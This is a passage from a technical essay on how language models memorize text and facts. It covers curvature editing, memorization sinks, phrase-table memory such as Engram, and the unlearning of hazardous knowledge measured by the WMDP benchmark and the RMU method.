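The effect on other tasks varied widely. Closed-book questions require the model to recall a fact, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer.

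| Task | Share of original performance kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, from 76.4% to 81.2% correct |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page, from 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page, from 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems, from 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages, from 99.9% to 3.4% |

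The two versions of TriviaQA are the most useful comparison because both require the model to write answers to trivia questions. The edited model kept 95% of its performance with the page in its context window and 83% without it, so the edit damages the model's ability to recall facts from its weights more than its ability to read them from the context.

A word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities shows how the edit affects mathematics. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly works out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and it writes the sum as 20 + 80 + 160, but it gives the answer as 220. The unedited model writes the same steps and gets the correct answer, 260.

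Other tests point to calculation as the problem. On a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. Accuracy in counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized some sums, or that it may calculate using precise weight directions that few other inputs use. The second explanation is compatible with both the "bag of heuristics" and helix accounts of addition.

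A model can lose recitation without losing most of its arithmetic or factual recall. BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages nearly as well, yet it kept 90% of performance on GSM8K and 98% on closed-book TriviaQA. (It did more damage elsewhere, including on a test of adjective order, and often replaced a suppressed passage with the word "measure" repeated many times.) Much of the curvature edit's damage to arithmetic and factual recall therefore probably comes from deleting so many flat components at once. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* acknowledges that the edit can be "heavy-handed" and suggests training useful abilities back in afterwards.

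### A vision model with false labels

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because researchers can induce memorization themselves. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens, and gave 10% of its training images random labels. No rule predicts these labels, so the network can learn them only by memorization.

The edit reduced how often the network gave the memorized false label for these images from 81.6% to 3.5%, and increased how often it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned to recognize most of the mislabeled images, but the memorized labels were overriding that ability. SVD removed as many false labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images. Measuring curvature clearly helped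 here, unlike in the larger language model.

Networks trained with stronger weight decay separated memorized images from ordinary ones more sharply, and the separation increased greatly at a weight decay of about 0.3. This fits the role of weight decay in grokking. But the separation may be unusually clean in this experiment because a random label conflicts with everything else the network has learned about an image. Memorized sentences are harder to remove cleanly because they usually follow the same grammar as other text.

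### Rare and common facts

Merullo and colleagues also tested 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy on the most common ones, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by only a few percentage points. Accuracy on the rarest relations fell sharply, by 78% of its original level for companies and their chief executives.

A few sample outputs suggest that recited text may follow the same pattern. After the edit, the model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution, but when given the line "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, it kept repeating "toil and trouble".

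Averaging accounts for this gradient quite naturally. A direction's average curvature depends on how many inputs use it and how strongly they depend on it. In their study of why larger models learn more, Huang and colleagues derive a similar rule for a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once. If task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and feature $j$ contributes $\lambda_{k,j}$ to performance on it, the feature's utility is

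$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

They prove that the best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility. For example, a feature worth 10 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.1. A feature worth 1 in a task that makes up half the data has a utility of 0.5, so it takes priority over the first. The curvature edit uses a similar rule to choose which components to keep, so it may affect a model in much the same way as making it smaller.

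Results from Pythia also partly fit this picture. Eichin and colleagues found that, in the lower layers, both weight decay and training on other text kept weakening the model's memory of texts it had memorized from many copies. Weight decay had little effect on memorized rare texts in the second half of training, as one would expect if those texts lie in little-used directions.

The evidence for the gradient has some weaknesses. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations using results from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data, instead of counting how often each fact appears in OLMo 2's training data. Those results track frequency only roughly. The relations also differ in other ways, such as how often a rule of thumb gives the right answer. Comparing common and rare facts within the same relation would avoid this problem.

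### Does the edit remove whatever is fragile?

Recitation, arithmetic and the recall of rare facts may simply be the easiest abilities to damage. If so, almost any large change to the weights would produce similar results, and we could learn little from curvature about how the model stores these abilities.

There is good evidence that models easily lose facts when weights are removed. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed weights from six models with up to 33 billion weights, using standard compression methods that don't target memorization. Removing more than about 30% of the weights noticeably reduced recall of facts. The ability to learn a rule from examples in the prompt didn't decline by a similar amount until about 60% were removed. Models trained at a smaller size from the start showed the same pattern, as the utility rule predicts.

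Arithmetic is fragile too. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B greatly reduced its accuracy on 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, even though the model had to produce only the first token of each answer. The format of a test also matters. After the researchers removed a quarter of Llama's layers and fine-tuned it, the model kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer. Test format could therefore explain some of the variation in the curvature results, although it wouldn't explain the difference between the two versions of TriviaQA.

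General fragility doesn't explain the sheep problem as well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that setting 70% of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 87.6% to 28.1%, while recall of facts declined more gradually. In the paper's example of a failure, the compressed model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step of the problem. After the curvature edit, by contrast, the model kept the steps but got the sum wrong. These are single examples, but they suggest that the two kinds of damage affect different parts of the process.

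The tasks that suffered most from the curvature edit had generally made more use of flat directions before it, which may help explain the damage. For example, memorized text activated the flattest half of the input patterns about 1.6 times as strongly as a set of open-book questions did. Fragility and narrow use are also closely related, since an ability that depends on a few directions may have no backup if those directions are removed.

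Still, low curvature doesn't mean that a direction is used for memorization. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature on 256 samples of web text and then trained models only in the flat directions. The models learned mathematics and programming about as well as with other training methods, and kept more of their general knowledge. A direction is flat only relative to the text used to measure it. If that text contains little arithmetic, even a general method for addition could lie in directions that look flat.

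Flat directions can also hold new facts. When Ikram and colleagues restricted factual edits to these directions, the models lost less than 1% of their general capabilities on average. The curvature edit harms those capabilities far more because it makes a much larger change. Xiao and colleagues derive a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the size of the change. Deleting everything in the flat directions can therefore do considerable harm, even though a small change there does almost none.

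### Gradient or sharp break

The context reading predicts that items become gradually easier to separate as they become rarer, whereas the weights reading predicts a sharp break between two groups. Two results favor the context reading. Merullo and colleagues report a mostly smooth decline from logic to recitation, and the losses across relations also seem to vary with frequency rather than fall into two groups.

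However, the edited model kept at least 66% of its performance on mathematics but at most 16% on recitation. Scoring explains part of this gap, because longer passages are easier to fail. At 93% accuracy per token, a model would complete 80% of three-token answers, 56% of eight-token quotations and 3% of 48-token passages. But the edited model completed only 16% of the quotations. Recited text therefore does seem to depend more on flat directions than most facts do, though the difference could be one of degree.

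Average accuracy could also hide a sharp split between facts. If half the facts in a relation were in a separate store and half were not, deleting the store would cut accuracy on that relation by half, which would look like an intermediate result. Measuring how much the deletion lowers the probability of each answer could reveal the split. Two distinct clusters, one with large drops and one with almost none, would support the weights reading.

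The simplest version of the weights reading predicts that skills survive when the item-specific weights are removed, so the damage to arithmetic counts against it. Logical reasoning survives, which fits that reading better but also fits the context reading if logic and recited text overlap very little in the weights. On either reading, a fact's rarity doesn't make it safe to delete on its own, because removing flat directions also affects other rare facts and some useful skills.

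The gradient also bears on which memories the slow learner should keep. In Sun and colleagues' model, this depends on how predictable a relationship is, not on how often it comes up. Facts about chief executives are a poor test of that idea because companies replace their chief executives, so the training text contains conflicting answers as well as few examples. A better test would compare rare facts that never change, such as the birthplaces of obscure scientists, with common facts that change often. The edit should do more damage to the birthplaces if frequency matters more, and to the changing facts if predictability does.

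## Why memorized text mixes with general ability, and how a separate store changes this

Entanglement occurs when a network uses the same weights for a specific item and a general ability, so that removing one harms the other. This would explain why the curvature edit stopped most recitation but also made a language model worse at predicting ordinary text. If ordinary training causes entanglement, better editing methods can only partly solve the problem, and developers may have to change how they train the model.

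### Stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues tested for entanglement by controlling what a small model memorized. They trained a network with about 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. After training, the network's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories and tried to remove the strings from the network instead of the stories.

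The researchers used two existing methods to look for the neurons responsible for the memorized text. One learns which neurons to switch off. The other, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to predicting the memorized text. If a method finds the right neurons, switching them off should raise the loss on the memorized text without changing the loss on new stories.

Integrated gradients removed the random strings well and did little damage. It was less effective on the repeated stories and did more damage to the model's predictions on new ones. The other method did more damage overall, and it also worked less well on the stories than on the strings. The losses on repeated and new stories fell together during training, whereas networks trained on false labels tend to memorize those labels in a separate phase.

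Some of this damage isn't evidence of entanglement, because the repeated stories also taught the model how stories go in general. A model trained without those 100 stories did worse on new ones, so even a perfect removal, which would restore the model to that state, would hurt its performance on new stories. Random strings teach nothing useful about stories, so removing them perfectly should do no damage.

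### Why gradient descent spreads a memory out

Suppose a layer predicts the next word of a memorized story from five features of the text, each with strength 1. Four of the features, such as "someone is speaking", also appear in other stories, and the fifth appears only in this one. The score for the correct word is too low by 1. Raising the weight on the fifth feature by 1 would correct the score, and a developer could later remove the memory by undoing that one change.

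Gradient descent instead changes each weight in proportion to its input, $\Delta w = \eta\, d\, x$, so with $\eta = 0.2$ it raises all five weights by 0.2. Undoing the change to the fifth weight removes only a fifth of the memory, and the rest is in weights that other stories use. A random string shares few features with ordinary stories, so more of the change goes into weights that no other text uses.

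Training on other stories will undo some of the changes to the shared weights, just as interleaved practice separated the penguin from the robin, but only the changes that make those other stories harder to predict. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear network, the memory won't end up entirely in the unique direction. Their proof uses an earlier result that gradient descent from a suitable starting point reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit all the training examples. If the five weights start at zero, putting the whole correction in one of them adds $1^2 = 1$ to this sum, while spreading it evenly adds only $5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.2$.

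The theorem assumes that a network can memorize natural text by making small adjustments to features it already uses, without harming its performance on the other examples. It rules out only complete separation and doesn't establish how much of a memory ends up in shared weights.

### How the curvature edit fits in

Merullo and colleagues succeeded in removing passages that were also natural text, partly because their curvature edit deletes directions in weight space, whereas Ghosal and colleagues switched off whole neurons. Deleting directions can separate a fact from a skill even when both use the same weights.

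The two experiments also use different standards for removal. One tests exact recitation, which is easy to disrupt, so removing only the part of a memory that lies in little-used directions may be enough. The other measures loss, which also reflects any part of the memory that remains. The curvature edit did raise loss on ordinary text, by about 0.18 per token. Both results make sense if memorized text lies partly in directions that few other inputs use and partly in directions that many use.

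### Forcing the two apart

One remedy is to decide in advance where the model will store memorized text. Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in each MLP layer into two groups. Training on the repeated stories changed only the first group's weights, and training on all other stories changed only the second group's, but the model used both groups for every prediction. This is a form of gradient routing, which other researchers have used to isolate knowledge of dangerous subjects.

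It failed in two ways. Even with every neuron switched on, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. The repeated stories made up 39% of all the stories the model trained on, counting repeats, and the general neurons could learn nothing from them. Switching off the memorization neurons made the predictions even worse, by an amount that grew as training went on.

The second failure is surprising because the general neurons had never trained on the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation, in which parts of a network come to depend on each other because they train together. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 1, and the memorization neurons contribute 0.3 because the story resembles those they trained on. Gradient descent then adjusts the general neurons to contribute the remaining 0.7, so deleting the memorization neurons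 lowers the output from 1 to 0.7.

For a simplified linear network, they prove that the resulting error is at least proportional to $N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of training steps since the memorized example last appeared. This bound grows for only about $1/\gamma$ steps and then shrinks, so the evidence that the problem keeps getting worse comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

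### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues designed memorization sinks to avoid both problems. In their main small experiment, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are shared, which means they are active for and learn from every text. The other 30% form a pool of sink neurons. Each text has an identification number that selects a fixed, random 30% of the pool, and only those sink neurons are active when the model trains on that text. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

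Nobody labels which information is specific to a text. The separation relies on the cycle of learning and forgetting, which Eichin and colleagues traced to conflicting updates from other training data. A shared neuron receives the updates from every other text, but a sink neuron receives only 30% of them.

The simple calculation of an item's final strength can be used to roughly estimate the difference. In that calculation, a rare item that lost half its strength between exposures settled at just under 10%. With 30% as many conflicting updates, a sink neuron would lose only about 19% between exposures, so the strength would settle at about 22%.

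The sink neurons' advantage then grows. Once they predict a text well, the remaining error is small, so each repetition stores less about that text in the shared neurons, while training on other texts continues to erase what was already there. Information that is useful for many texts stays in the shared neurons because those texts keep reinforcing it. Co-adaptation is also less of a problem, since the set of active sink neurons changes from text to text and the shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular set.

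In one test, the same story appeared every 40 training steps. Late in ordinary training, the loss on this story still swung widely between exposures. With sink neurons, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower, as expected if these neurons were protecting the memory.

With the pool switched off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model and better than one that had never seen the 100 repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, so the shared neurons still held some of the text.

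The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with a small set of repeated TinyStories mixed in. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models also predicted unseen stories about as well as, or better than, models trained on each story only once.

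Closing half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories would usually be enough to prevent recitation. If the loss were 2 on unseen stories and 0.01 on repeated ones, a loss halfway between would mean the model typically gave each correct token a probability of 37%. At that rate, it would have almost no chance of producing 48 correct tokens in a row. But 37% is far above the 14% for an unseen story, so much of the memory would remain in the shared weights.

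These are small training runs by current standards, and the method depends on recognizing repeated copies of the same text. It still worked when up to 10% of the copies had wrong identification numbers, but much less well at 50%. The researchers hadn't tested whether a determined user could extract the text with unusual prompts.

The result favors the context reading, which predicts that reserved neurons will move memorized text out of the shared weights. If the weights reading were right, adding these neurons should have made little difference.

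### Deleting one Wikipedia article

Memorization sinks remove all the specific information at once. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted the sinks so that a developer can remove one source and keep the others. They call the resulting models NULLs. They trained one with a billion weights on Wikipedia, making seven passes through the text and treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source.

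Each MLP layer in this model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sink neurons. An article's title determines which 100 sink neurons are active for it. Two articles share about one sink neuron on average, although each sink neuron is active for about 75,000 articles. This is similar to pattern separation in the dentate gyrus, where around 1% of neurons are active at a time. When someone uses the model, software finds the article most similar to the prompt and switches on its sink neurons. To unlearn an article, the developer stops the software from selecting its neurons, and the model uses those of the next most similar article instead.

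The researchers tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and counted a fact as known if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the average of several plausible wrong ones. They also trained another model without the target articles, which is the standard that any unlearning method tries to match. This let them sort the facts into three kinds:

- Shared facts appear in several articles.
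- Unique facts appear only in the deleted article, and the retrained model can't answer them.
- Inferred facts also appear only in the deleted article, but the retrained model answers them correctly anyway.

Switching off an article's sinks sharply reduced recall of its unique facts and left recall of the shared and inferred facts almost unchanged. Recall of all three kinds of fact was close to the retrained model's. Two other methods, which trained an ordinary model to give the article's text a lower probability, reduced recall of facts in similar articles about as fast as recall of the target article's facts.

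A fact can survive the deletion of the only article that states it if the model can infer it from what it learned elsewhere. Suppose an article about a village church in Tuscany mentions that the church is Catholic and that builders finished it in 1387. Without the article, a model can still guess "Catholic" because it has learned from other articles that Tuscany is in Italy and that most Italian churches are Catholic. It can't infer the date this way. The knowledge behind the guess is in the shared neurons, where many articles reinforce it, or in the sinks of a similar article.

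Even a model that never saw the article can guess the answer, so deleting the source more thoroughly wouldn't help. To stop the model from answering, a developer would have to remove the other sources that imply the answer or weaken the model's ability to infer it. Inferred facts also come from a general rule, so they aren't facts in the strict sense.

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one set of sinks for all the books. With those sinks off, the model closely matched one that had never trained on the books, both in its loss on their text and in its answers to questions about them. Given the first words of the series, it continued with a report about a city council. Optimized prompts didn't recover noticeably more of the books' text from it than from the model that had never trained on them. Further training on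 some of the text helped both models about equally on the rest. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books through further training recovered its knowledge of them within ten steps.

The design seems to reduce general ability very little, though the evidence is limited. The model with this design averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. Both scores are low, and on one benchmark with two options per question, the models scored only 53% and 51%, where guessing would score about 50%. A modest loss of reasoning ability could therefore easily go unnoticed.

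Switching off a set of sinks also leaves its weights in the model, where someone with a copy could switch them back on. A developer could set the neurons to zero permanently, but the experiments didn't test this, and with these settings it would quickly affect other articles. Each deletion would remove 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons in every layer. After 55 deletions, about half the pool would be gone, including about half of each remaining article's sinks.

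Storing each item in its own entry avoids this problem. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Models Designed to Forget*. Each training image has an entry with a fixed key for finding it and a trained vector for details specific to it. Deleting the entry removes that vector completely. To limit co-adaptation, they randomly hid either the image or its vector during training, so the network learned to work with either one alone.

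### A lookup table for phrases

The designs described so far separate information by source. Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, separates it by phrase. The name is neuroscientists' term for the physical trace of a memory. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram as a large table of vectors attached to an otherwise ordinary transformer.

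At each position, the software takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalization. For a text that ends in "Princess of Wales", these might be "of Wales" and the full phrase. Eight fixed formulas, called hash functions, convert each phrase into row numbers in eight tables, and the software joins the vectors from those rows. Different phrases sometimes share a row, but rarely in all eight tables.

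The same phrase always retrieves the same vectors, whatever the rest of the text is about. A gate therefore decides how much of the result to use. If $\hat h$ is the model's running vector and $\hat k$ is a key computed from the retrieved vectors, both rescaled to a standard size, the gate is

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\hat h \cdot \hat k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the retrieved information by $\alpha$ before adding it to the running vector. A poor match with the context gives a value near 0, so the model mostly ignores that entry.

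Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer is divided into many small networks called experts and only a few are active for each token. One model has 72 experts per layer to choose from. The other has 55 and puts the 5.7 billion weights this saves into a table. Both trained on the same 262 billion tokens and use the same number of weights per token.

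| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH | Reasoning | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8% | 40.8% |

Reasoning gained most from the table, while recall of facts, as measured by PopQA, barely changed. This suggests that the table is not simply a store of facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that it reduces the work the early layers have to do. They reproduce an earlier example in which an ordinary model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first layers represent a country, later ones a royal title, and only the sixth represents Diana herself. A table can supply some of this information immediately, which leaves more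 layers for other processing. Consistent with this, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model.

The table can't completely replace the experts, because a table can't do calculations that depend on context. In smaller models with a fixed total size, the loss was lowest when the table made up 20 to 25% of the weights that aren't active for a given token. Giving it a much larger share made the predictions worse.

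### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table's output in the finished model. The model kept 29 to 44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the context window. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

The test doesn't quite establish this. The model had always trained with the table, so the other layers may never have learned to recognize many names without it. A model that can't recognize "Princess of Wales" can't recall facts about her, even if its MLP layers hold those facts. The table could work more like an index, as the neurons for famous people seem to do. The small gains on PopQA and TriviaQA fit this explanation better than the idea that the table holds most of the facts. The researchers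 also left out reasoning and other mixed tasks, because removing a part the model had trained with makes those results hard to interpret. So the test doesn't show how well skills survive without the table.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with a phrase table, by altering only the table's entries. For each fact, the method calculated what the table would have to add at the end of the subject's name for the model to give the new answer in several wordings. It then solved for changes to the entries that would produce this addition, with a larger penalty for changing entries that many texts use.

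After 2,000 edits to the table, the model gave the new answer for 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of reworded questions. Its score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. With a leading method that edits the experts instead of the table, the score was 67.1% on reworded questions and fell to 63.5% on unrelated facts. After 5,000 edits to the table, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

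This makes the table a good place to change facts, but it doesn't show that the old facts were stored there. An edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, as part D did in the invented company network. Access to the entries also depends on wording, although a fact is by definition independent of its wording. About 2% of the new wordings retrieved none of the fact's edited entries, and these accounted for half of the failures on new wordings.

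### When a phrase table doesn't help

A network may also learn not to use such a table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models that one researcher built from scratch. The larger has 10.2 billion weights and was trained with a phrase table of another 1.8 billion. The gates in both models closed almost completely, with average values between 0.0001 and 0.0031 by the end of pretraining. Deleting the table from the larger model changed its loss by less than 0.001.

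Vollmer suggests that the early layers already combined neighboring tokens, which left the table with little to add, and that too many phrases shared the same rows. The gate's design may also matter, because it depends only on the running vector, whereas DeepSeek's gate compares that vector with the retrieved entry. Cheng and colleagues found that removing this comparison was among the most harmful changes to their design. Vollmer tested none of these explanations separately, and because of a software error, part of the network trained with a different optimizer than intended.

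In *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (August 2026), Bi, Chen and colleagues studied when this kind of memory helps with scientific questions. They added Engram-style tables to two finished Qwen models and trained them on tens of thousands of examples from biology and chemistry, with mixed results. In Qwen2.5-7B, the table raised accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols from 46% to 53%, but lowered accuracy on a test of molecular structure from 63% to 56%. It did not change how well the model put the steps of a protocol in order.

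The table's effect also depended on the type of question. It improved results by 4.7 percentage points in one comparison on chemistry problems where the original model had reasoned incorrectly, but lowered them by about 4 points on chemistry problems where that model gave inconsistent answers. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because almost any change to a model will correct some answers in a set chosen for the model's mistakes. The best layer for the table also varied between tasks.

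Bi and colleagues got better results on most measures with rules that decide, for each question, whether to use the table and in which layers. They added their tables after pretraining, so their findings don't contradict DeepSeek's. Their results suggest, though, that a retrieved association can interfere with reasoning that would otherwise have worked.

### Are these fast stores?

The new designs mostly keep similar items apart, as a fast store must, but they generally can't learn an item from a single exposure.

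| Design | How it learns an item | What keeps items apart |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization sinks | Gradient descent on repeated copies | A random set of neurons for each text |
| NULLs | Gradient descent over seven passes | A random set of neurons for each source, with about 1% overlap |
| Engram | Gradient descent, at five times the usual learning rate | Separate entries for different phrases |
| EngramEdit | A calculation after training | Separate entries for different phrases |

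EngramEdit comes closest to fast learning because it can add a fact without retraining the rest of the model. But it needs outside software to supply the new answer and identify which words name the subject. The hippocampus has to record an experience as it happens, without advance information about what will matter later.

None of the designs replays information from the separate store to the shared weights, either. In a NULLs model, the shared neurons learn general information directly from the articles, while the sinks collect what is left over. This resembles the division that Sun and colleagues recommend for the brain, where the slow learner stores predictable relationships and the hippocampus stores the rest, although NULLs reach it without consolidation.

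The designs also can't do everything the hippocampus does with its separate records. A NULLs model uses the sinks of only one article at a time, so it can't combine details specific to different articles, the way people combine the pairs A–B and B–C to infer that A goes with C. Engram can't separate two occasions described in the same words. Someone who parks on Level 3 one day and Level 5 the next needs two memories, but the phrase "parked on level" retrieves the same entries both times.

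## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Most designs that keep specific items apart have to be in place while a model trains. In a finished model, ordinary training has already mixed dangerous knowledge with everything else in the weights. How hard that knowledge is to remove should depend on whether it consists of rare facts or general skills, because the two use the weights in different ways.

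### Specialist facts and general skill

Parts of virology depend on rare facts. In the laboratory, researchers have to discover how a particular virus behaves under particular conditions, and someone who hasn't read the result usually can't work it out from general principles. Few other texts depend on such a finding.

Finding flaws in software leans more on skill. The program is usually available to read, so a model can have it in the context window. The task is to follow what the code does and notice a case its author overlooked. This works on programs nobody has seen before, and programmers use much the same ability to fix ordinary bugs. (Neither domain is pure. Virologists also need general reasoning, and attackers also need facts about particular systems.)

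The storage evidence suggests that specialist virology should be removable with fairly little damage to the model's other abilities. The curvature edit destroyed rare facts, such as the names of chief executives, much more readily than common facts or logical reasoning. Most of the damage should fall on neighboring subjects, which overlap most with virology. The model may still guess some answers from the general biology it keeps, as the NULLs model could with the Tuscan church.

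The ability to find software flaws may be harder to remove. If a model finds flaws with the same weights it uses to write and repair code, removing that ability should also damage its programming. In that case, a method that leaves programming intact has probably removed only facts about attack tools, or has disrupted the model's answers about security without removing the underlying skill.

### What the WMDP benchmark measures

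Researchers mostly test removal with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A public list of dangerous facts would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts also removed any question they considered sensitive. To check whether the public questions could stand in for the sensitive ones, the researchers tested a model on 122 of the withheld biology questions. Both before and after unlearning, the model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions.

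The benchmark reflects the difference between the two domains. The biology questions mainly test knowledge. About 880 of the cybersecurity questions (44%) require interpreting program code or network data, so the questions themselves contain much of the information needed to answer them.

The four recent open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the chemistry questions don't test whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

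Low scores are hard to interpret because the answer options sometimes hint at the correct answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models could answer about 32% of the biology questions from the options alone. A model that did so and guessed on the rest would score about 49%. Using some of these hints may require a little biology, so a model with no knowledge of the subject would probably score lower than that, but still above the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that scores only 25% may therefore have lost the ability to process the questions properly, as well as the knowledge.

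### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which other methods are now usually compared against. RMU needs a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set is research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the retain set is text from Wikipedia.

RMU starts with a frozen copy of the model, one fairly early layer and a random direction $u$ of length 1. It then trains the model to minimize

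$$L = \underset{\text{forget}}{\mathbb{E}}\,\lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\underset{\text{retain}}{\mathbb{E}}\,\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the running vector of token $t$ at the chosen layer, and $h_t^{\text{frozen}}$ is the same vector in the frozen copy. The first term pushes the vectors of hazardous text towards a single point, $c\,u$. The second keeps the vectors of ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Training changes only the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

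Suppose the vectors have two entries, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10. Two hazardous words with the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) both move towards (6, 8). If they get there, later layers can't tell them apart. The new vector is also several times longer than the old ones, and Li and colleagues found that this extra length makes the vector hard for later layers to use.

RMU's loss doesn't refer to any place where the model stores a fact. It corrupts the activations that later layers take as input, but leaves those layers' weights, and any knowledge stored in them, unchanged.

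| Accuracy | Zephyr-7B | After RMU | Yi-34B | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 63.0% | 57.0% |
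| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

The damage is mostly to closely related subjects, as the interference formula predicts. Accuracy on introductory virology drops to about the level of guessing, although most of the subject is harmless and doctors need it. The retain set probably contributes, since it is general Wikipedia text and contains little information about which biology RMU should preserve. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

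Newer papers report a better balance between removing dangerous knowledge and preserving general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method with lower WMDP scores than RMU on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, and slightly higher MMLU scores. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports near-chance WMDP scores, with less damage than aggressive methods cause. It found books harder to unlearn than news, and attributes this to long narratives being entangled with general language ability.

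### A low score without any deletion

Changing a model's activations can bring its WMDP score close to chance while leaving its weights, and the knowledge stored in them, intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes the activations as the model processes a question. In Zephyr-7B, this lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the MMLU score by less than one point. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to private and copyrighted text, also without changing the weights. It calculates a correction that is close to zero for questions the model should still answer and that pushes the activations towards "I don't know" for the others.

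The correction may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, since users can't switch it off, but it is not enough for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Probes also don't establish whether RMU removes knowledge or only masks it. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of RMU-treated models and recovered almost nothing, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But RMU works by disrupting activations, so a probe would find little even if the weights still held every fact.

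### What further training brings back

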